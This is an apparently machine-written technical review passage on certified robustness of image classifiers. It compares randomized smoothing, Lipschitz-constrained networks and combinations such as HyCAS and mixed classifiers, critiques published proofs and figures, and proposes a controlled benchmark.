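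Certifying one ImageNet image, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, took about 28 hours on one graphics card, even though the procedure discarded unlikely classes early. Certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0, compared with 37.5% and 18.6% for the best of the other methods. For practical use, Chen and colleagues still recommend the classifier without the second layer of smoothing. They expect it to be more robust than the smoothed one, although they can prove much less about it.

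### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combined two trained networks. One, g, is accurate but fragile, and the other, h, is robust but less accurate. If w is the weight of the robust one, each class gets the score

(1 − w)·g + w·h,

where g and h are the two networks' probabilities for that class.

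The certificate assumes nothing about g. In the worst case, a perturbation makes g give a rival class a probability of 1 and the predicted class 0, which costs the predicted class 1 − w. The prediction survives if h still favours the same class by at least

m = (1 − w)/w.

At w = 0.8, h needs a lead of 0.25. At w = ½ it needs a lead of 1, which leaves no room for perturbation. Mixing raw scores would not work because they have no upper limit, so g could outweigh any lead.

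If each of h's probabilities has a Lipschitz constant L, its lead shrinks by at most 2L per unit of distance, so the radius is (lead − m)/(2L). If h is a smoothed classifier with scores p₁ and p₂, Bai and colleagues apply the probit bound to the weighted scores and get

radius = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(w·p₁) − Φ⁻¹(w·p₂ + 1 − w)).

This radius is valid but loose. The probit bound allows for a base score that jumps between 0 and 1, whereas the weighted score of the top class never exceeds w. One can instead apply the probit bound to h itself and find the distance at which its lead could fall to m. When p₂ = 1 − p₁, this gives

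radius = σ·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹((1 + m)/2)).

The table compares the results for σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.99. The linear radius uses 0.80, the halved constant for a smoothed score.

| Weight w of the robust classifier | Lead required | Linear radius | Bai and colleagues' smoothing radius | Probit bound applied to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
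| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 |

At w = 0.8, the published smoothing radius is smaller than even the linear one. It also cannot exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(w), which is 0.42 here, no matter how confident h is, while the direct version has no such limit.

This affects the main certified experiment, in which Bai and colleagues mixed a smoothed classifier with a standard network that had 97.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared the mixture with a plain smoothed classifier that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy as the mixture. With the Lipschitz certificate, the mixture certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones, but the plain classifier certified more images with the smoothing certificate. Bai and colleagues suggest that smoothed classifiers have too little confidence under large perturbations to suit mixing. The loose formula may explain the result just as much, and the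 comparison could be rerun with the direct radius without new training.

Even with the best formula, mixing cannot certify an image that h does not certify alone, because the certificate requires h to be right by a larger lead. Mixing can improve accuracy on clean images, depending on how confident h is. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Bai and colleagues measured an average lead of 0.77 on attacked images that it classified correctly, but only 0.43 on clean images that it got wrong. The standard network's average lead on clean images it got right was 0.98. The standard network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images, while the mixture usually keeps the robust network's prediction under attack.

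Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, let a third network choose w for each image. They adapted this network from a detector of adversarial inputs, so it should give the robust classifier more weight when an image looks attacked. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combination reached 85.21% clean accuracy, ten points higher than any model then listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its accuracy was 38.72% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

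These are accuracies under attack. The certificate holds only for a fixed w, since an attacker may also fool the network that chooses w. But if that network can never set w below some floor above ½, the certificate for that floor is valid at every input, because a larger w only reduces the lead that h needs.

### How HyCAS gets a constant of 2

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyCAS, a design that puts the noise inside the network. It replaces each convolutional layer of a residual network with three parallel streams. The first is a spectrally normalized convolution. The second mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, then applies randomly drawn filters that are rescaled to have a Lipschitz constant of about 1. The third removes the highest spatial frequencies before applying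 a normalized convolution.

Each stream also contains attention noise, which multiplies every feature by a random number between 0 and 1 and adds the product to the feature. This at most doubles the feature, so a stream with a constant of 1 before the noise has a constant of at most 2 after it. The third stream adds noise twice, which would raise the bound to 4, so Dhar and colleagues scale down its skip connection to bring the bound back to 2. A weighted average then merges the streams, with separate weights for each channel. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the whole block has a constant of at most 2.

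The proof has several gaps. Averaging preserves the constant only if every channel uses the same weights. Suppose one stream maps a number x to (2x, 0) and another maps it to (0, 2x), so each has a constant of 2. If the first channel comes entirely from the first stream and the second channel entirely from the second, the result is (2x, 2x), which has a constant of 2.83. With three streams, the constant can reach 3.46. According to the paper's formula, the block then adds attention noise once more after the merge, which can double the constant.

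The proof also requires the random numbers to be independent of the image, but the method in the appendix computes them by adding noise to attention maps of the current features. If a feature equals 100 and a small change to the image raises its multiplier from 0.5 to 0.6, the product rises by 10.

Even if each block had a Lipschitz constant of 2, a stack of blocks would have a larger bound, because the blocks' bounds multiply, and ResNet-110, the network used on CIFAR-10, has more than 100 convolutional layers. After training, Dhar and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the last layer by 2 divided by the product of the blocks' bounds. This gives the network a constant of 2 if the blocks' bounds are right, but it would do the same for any network with a finite bound. The scores shrink by the same factor as the constant, so the certified radius does not change. With twenty blocks that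 each have a bound of 2, a score gap must be about a million before rescaling to be 2 afterward, which is enough for a radius of 0.5.

### Which classifier the HyCAS certificate covers

The constant of 2 is meant for the expected raw scores, averaged over the network's internal noise but with no noise on the input. Averaging cannot raise a Lipschitz constant that holds for every draw of the noise. If each score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the gap between the top two changes by at most 4, so

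radius = (top score − runner-up's score)/4.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' formula would give a radius √2 times as large from the same constant. Estimating the expected scores requires sampling. The paper describes a confidence bound from 100,000 draws, but its certification algorithm uses a single fixed draw.

The algorithm also runs ordinary smoothing with Gaussian input noise and returns whichever certificate has the larger radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers base classifiers with internal randomness, so the smoothing certificate is valid without any Lipschitz constant. Choosing the larger radius is not valid here, because the two certificates apply to different classifiers. Suppose smoothing returns A with a radius of 0.5 and the Lipschitz branch returns B with a radius of 0.1. After the input moves by 0.35, A's radius may fall to 0.15 while B's rises to 0.45. The algorithm would then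 return B, even though the input is still within the 0.5 radius certified for A.

### Certified and attacked accuracy of HyCAS

The next table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, NIH-CXR contains chest X-rays, and EyePACS contains images of the retina. ARS is a smoothing method that adapts to each image in several steps.

| Dataset | Plain smoothing, radius 0.5 | ARS, 0.5 | HyCAS, 0.5 | Plain smoothing, radius 1.0 | ARS, 1.0 | HyCAS, 1.0 |
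|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 50.2% | 54.8% | 23.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| ImageNet | – | 50.3% | 53.9% | – | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| HAM10000 | 52.1% | 55.1% | 60.4% | 12.2% | 32.8% | 36.6% |
| NIH-CXR | 39.9% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 21.8% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| EyePACS | – | 51.5% | 53.2% | – | 37.5% | 41.5% |

Dhar and colleagues report that HyCAS's largest gain in certified accuracy over ARS was about 7.3 points, on chest X-rays at σ = 1.0 and a radius of 1.0 (41.4% versus 34.1%).

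Some of the paper's figures cannot be right under its stated settings. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, no smoothing certificate can exceed a radius of 0.95, but the paper reports 15.7% certified accuracy for plain smoothing on chest X-rays at σ = 0.25 and a radius of 1.0. It also reports 8.5% for HyCAS on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with the same noise. Only the Lipschitz branch could certify that radius, and it would need a score gap of 8 after the rescaling.

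The table above omits Dhar and colleagues' ImageNet results for plain smoothing, which seem to be in the wrong columns in their paper. They list accuracies of 67.1% at radius 0, 48.7% at 0.25 and zero at 0.5, whereas Cohen and colleagues reported almost the same first two accuracies at radii of 0 and 0.5. This makes HyCAS's lead over plain smoothing look larger than it was.

Dhar and colleagues trained HyCAS adversarially for the tests against attacks. The strongest competitor was CTRW, which draws its convolution filters at random. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack. NCT-CRC contains microscope images of bowel tissue.

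| Dataset | CTRW, changes up to 8/255 | HyCAS, 8/255 | CTRW, 16/255 | HyCAS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR | 84.5% | 86.9% | 72.6% | 74.4% |
| NCT-CRC | 86.7% | 88.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| HAM10000 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 51.2% | 53.1% |
| EyePACS | 69.7% | 71.8% | 56.1% | 58.3% |

HyCAS leads in every comparison, but by less than either method's standard deviation across five training runs. Its leads are larger but less reliable under APGD, a gradient-based attack with an automatic step size. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a lead of about ten points under APGD at the largest perturbation, 0.08 per pixel value. But on all four datasets, HyCAS's means and standard deviations are the same under APGD as under an older, weaker attack, while most competitors' accuracies fall.

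The attacks also held the internal noise fixed while searching for a perturbation. Dhar and colleagues report no attack on HyCAS that averages over the noise, though they note that such attacks have often broken randomized defences.

Their ablation adds the components one at a time on CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.5. Accuracy under attack is measured with input changes of up to 8/255.

| Components | Certified accuracy at 0.75 | Accuracy under attack |
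|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| Plus normalized convolutions | 36.9% | 61.2% |
| Plus random filters | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| Plus frequency filtering | 42.3% | 66.7% |
| Plus attention noise | 44.3% | 70.1% |

At face value, the Lipschitz constraint contributes 4.5 of the 11.9 points of certified accuracy, and the two sources of internal noise contribute 5.3. But the random filters and frequency filtering also add whole streams to the network. The complete ResNet-110 version has twice the parameters of the original and needs 15.6 times the computation per pass. The table includes no ordinary network of that size, so extra capacity could account for part of each gain. The complete version takes 5.14 milliseconds per pass, so processing 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes more than eight minutes, compared with about half a minute for the original network.

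## How the combinations compare with the best single methods in 2026

Papers that combine smoothing with Lipschitz bounds usually measure their gains against an older version of one of the two methods. Both methods have since improved separately, so a combination published in 2021 or 2024 may no longer beat either.

### The best Lipschitz networks

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a network with L = 1 to two billion parameters. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve distances. Many earlier designs compute each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters during training, which is slow. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity. It approximates this second matrix with a few terms of a power series, and once per epoch it corrects the result by moving it to the nearest orthogonal matrix.

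LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one pixel. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and change its sign, so they use shifts instead of convolutions.

Its main rival is BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. At a radius of 0.14 on CIFAR-10, LipNeXt leads a BRONet of about the same size by only 0.6 percentage points of certified accuracy. At 0.42 it leads by 3.4. (Lipschitz papers write these radii as 36/255 and 108/255.)

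Extra training data matters more. Adding diffusion-generated images to the training set raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at radius 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points.

### The best smoothed classifiers

The strongest CIFAR-10 results for a single small network without extra data come from Sun and colleagues' 2024 critique of the average certified radius. They trained a ResNet-110 mainly on images it already classified well under noise. With extra data, the usual approach is to denoise images with a diffusion model and then classify them with a large pretrained classifier.

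Two 2025 papers improved on that approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier with an adversarial objective and reports gains on CIFAR-10 of 2.7% at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8% at 1.0. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to give matching internal representations to an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to classify. The network classifies each noisy copy in a single pass, without a separate denoiser. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than with denoising, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with 85 times less computation on average. DensePure, by comparison, took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies.

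The table gives certified accuracy for the main baselines. For smoothing, it shows the best result at each radius across noise levels and, where there are several, training methods. The denoising row uses Delattre and colleagues' 2024 measurements.

| Dataset and method | Extra training data | Radius 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, 68 million parameters | None | 70.6% | 42.5% | – | – | 1 |
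| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 64 million | None | 71.2% | 45.9% | – | – | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million | Generated images | 81.7% | 55.8% | – | – | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed ResNet-110 | None | – | – | 59.3% | 38.9% | About 100,000 |
| ImageNet, BRONet, 86 million | Generated images | 40.7% | – | – | – | 1 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion | None | 41.2% | – | – | 22.4% | 1 |
| ImageNet, smoothed ResNet-50 | None | – | – | 55.8% | 44.0% | About 100,000 |
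| ImageNet, denoising and a large classifier | Pretraining images | – | – | 69.6% | 51.6% | About 10,000 |

Papers on smoothing and on Lipschitz networks rarely report results at the same radius, but some comparisons are possible because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. A smoothed ResNet-110 certifies 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least 59.3% at 0.42. That is more than the largest LipNeXt certifies at 0.42, even though LipNeXt was trained with generated images and has about 300 times as many parameters.

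The order changes at a radius of 0.14. Interpolating between Sun and colleagues' results at 0 and 0.25 suggests that a smoothed ResNet-110 trained with noise certifies about 73%. The best LipNeXt trained without extra data certifies 73.2%, and training on generated images as well raises LipNeXt well above the smoothed ResNet-110.

On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead of Lipschitz certification. At a radius of 1.0, for which both kinds of method have published results, a smoothed ResNet-50 certifies almost twice as many images as a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. LipNeXt's advantage is that it needs less computation. The training times that Hu and colleagues report suggest that certifying an image should take less than 7 milliseconds on one graphics card.

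Lin and colleagues report much higher figures for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, including 76.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for uniform noise. These figures are not a valid standard for comparison because the method does not bound the error of its approximation.

### The combinations beside the single methods

The next table compares the combinations with the best single methods on CIFAR-10. A fully controlled comparison would use the same network, training data, σ and statistical method for both.

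| Method | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Passes per image | Gain reported in its own paper | What the comparison held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, generated images | At most 55.8% | 1 | 1.3 points over BRONet at 0.42 | Data |
| Smoothed ResNet-110 | 59.3% | 100,000 | 0.5 points over the best earlier training | All but the training method |
| Three networks with gradient penalties | 60.2% | 300,000 | 5.8 points over one network | Data and statistical method |
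| Noise level chosen for each image | 45.3% | 20,000 | 6.1 points over an earlier adaptive method | Data and the candidate values of σ |
| Softer class weights with the full radius formula | 60.2% | 100,000 | 2.0 points over votes | Network, data and the candidate values of σ |
| Smoothed Lipschitz network, larger of two radii | 43.8% | 100,000 | 2.7 points over the probit radius | Apparently all four |
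| Smoothed diffusion classifier | 70.7% | At least 10 million | About 6 points over DensePure | Neither network nor sample size |
| HyCAS | 54.8% | 100,000 | 4.6 points over an adaptive method | Data and σ |

The smoothed Lipschitz network gives the clearest evidence that a combined bound helps, but single methods of both kinds now beat it. At radius 0.14 it certifies 62.6%, compared with 71.2% for a LipNeXt that needs only one forward pass. At radius 0.5 it is more than 15 percentage points behind the smoothed ResNet-110. Delattre and colleagues published the result in 2024, so smoothing a newer Lipschitz network might do better.

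With better training, a single network also roughly matches the ensemble. At radii of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the ensemble of three networks certifies 39.5%, 30.3% and 20.3%, while the single ResNet-110 certifies 38.9%, 29.0% and 20.6% with a third of the passes.

The diffusion classifier has the highest certified accuracy in the table, but its Lipschitz theorem plays no part in that figure.

The table omits mixed classifiers, which certify only images that their robust member can certify alone. It also omits the 2025 radius of Delattre and colleagues, which relies on estimated local constants, and exact splitting noise, whose ℓ1 results have no direct equivalent in ℓ2.

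### Differences that prevent a direct ranking

A gain of two or three points means little when the two results come from separate papers. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 ImageNet images, and Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing studies use at most 1,000. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points with 500 images and 1 point with 10,000. Two certificates tested on the same images share most of this error, so a small gain within one paper can still be real.

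Papers also use different numbers of noisy copies, which changes the largest radius they can certify. At σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000.

Some results at different radii also come from different networks. Hu and colleagues trained one LipNeXt model on ImageNet for a radius of 0.14 and another for 1.0, so no single model has both of the certified accuracies in the first table. The first model classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, and the second 41.0%.

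Smoothing certificates have a small chance of being false because they rely on random sampling. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% risk makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. Deterministic certificates avoid this risk, but the software that computes them can still be wrong. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

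Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the low-precision arithmetic used in training. LipNeXt's 32 blocks contain 64 matrix multiplications. If rounding made each one stretch vectors by an extra 0.1%, the constant could reach 1.066 instead of 1, and the certified radii would be too large by the same factor.

### The cost of sampling in a segmentation test

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured how much computation sampling takes in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. They built a Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard segmentation network, and compared it with a smoothed, unconstrained version on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The table shows the share of pixels guaranteed to stay correct under attack.

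| Attack size | Certificate | Certified pixel accuracy | Passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 |

Smoothing took roughly 600 times as long to match the Lipschitz network. Going from 60 to 120 passes added only three seconds, so most of smoothing's time probably went to statistical tests on a million pixels. A classifier needs tests for only a few classes but usually needs far more passes.

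The comparison also favours the Lipschitz network because its certificate applies one attack budget to all the pixels together, while the smoothing certificate treats each pixel separately. Suppose each pixel in a group has a certified radius of 0.06 and the attack size is 0.10. Changing the predictions for two of them requires a perturbation of length at least √(0.06² + 0.06²), or 0.085, and changing three requires at least 0.104, so the Lipschitz certificate counts at most two as lost. The smoothing certificate counts the whole group as lost because each pixel's radius is below 0.10.

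Massena and colleagues certified a single Lipschitz network with both randomized smoothing and its Lipschitz bound, on 128-by-128 photographs of pets with an attack size of 0.1. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower. They did not test a combined bound, which might need fewer copies to overtake the Lipschitz bound. Any combination that estimates averages by sampling still needs many passes through the network.

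### Why average certified radius misleads

The average certified radius summarizes all radii in one number, which helps when papers report results at different radii, but it gives most weight to images that a network already classifies reliably. Raising p₁ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius, as much as raising p₁ from 0.5 to 0.78.

Sun and colleagues show how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the images. The other returns the correct class on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its true radius is at least 1.28 on every image. Yet with 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the larger average certified radius, at 0.565 compared with 0.544. With 100 copies its average is smaller, at 0.750 compared with 0.756, but with 200 it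 is larger again, at 0.913 compared with 0.909, and it stays larger with any higher number of copies.

To show that training can exploit this bias, they discarded hard images partway through training, sampled easy ones more often, and searched for noise vectors that still made the network misclassify the easy ones. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the average radius rose from 0.534 with ordinary noise training to 0.844, above the previous best of 0.815, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 51.5% to 42.0%. The larger average reflected a real gain in certified accuracy at large radii, but it hid the loss on hard images.

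The same bias affects the comparison of certificates on Delattre and colleagues' smoothed Lipschitz network. Smoothing alone gives an average radius 49% larger than the Lipschitz constant alone does, but the two certify almost the same share of images at a radius of 0.25.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius or the distribution of p₁ across the test images. The distribution of p₁ is useful for comparing training methods. But a combined bound certifies a larger radius from the same p₁, so its benefit would show up in certified accuracy at fixed radii, not in the distribution of p₁.

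### A test that would isolate the gain

A fair test would need two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, and four certificates:

1. The deterministic radius of a Lipschitz network.
2. Cohen and colleagues' radius for the same network under noise.
3. A combined radius for that smoothed network, from the same noisy copies.
4. Cohen and colleagues' radius for an unconstrained network under noise.

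Comparing the combined radius with Cohen and colleagues' radius on the Lipschitz network would isolate the benefit of the new bound. Adding the unconstrained network to the comparison would show whether that benefit makes up for the accuracy lost to the Lipschitz constraint.

The three smoothed certificates should use equal computation, the same risk α and the full two-class formula. The deterministic certificate needs only one pass, so the fairest way to include it is to plot certified accuracy against computation, as Massena and colleagues did when they varied the number of copies. σ should be chosen on separate images, and results should be reported at every radius from 0.14 to 1.0 on the full test set.

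Comparisons should allow Cohen and colleagues' radius to be computed from votes, even though a combined bound needs a smoother simplex map such as sparsemax. If both certificates had to use sparsemax, the combined bound might be larger only because sparsemax had weakened the other certificate.

LipNeXt would be a good candidate for the Lipschitz network. With L = 1 and σ = 0.25, the 2024 bound gains most when the class weights add up to about 0.63. Certifying a radius of 0.42 deterministically requires a margin of 0.60, so the combined bound should help most at about the margins LipNeXt already needs.

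Two groups have run parts of this test. In 2024, Delattre and colleagues reported the first three of these certificates on CIFAR-10, apparently for one network, but did not include an unconstrained network of the same size. Massena and colleagues compared deterministic and smoothing certificates on one Lipschitz network, and separately compared a Lipschitz network with an unconstrained one, but neither experiment included a combined bound.
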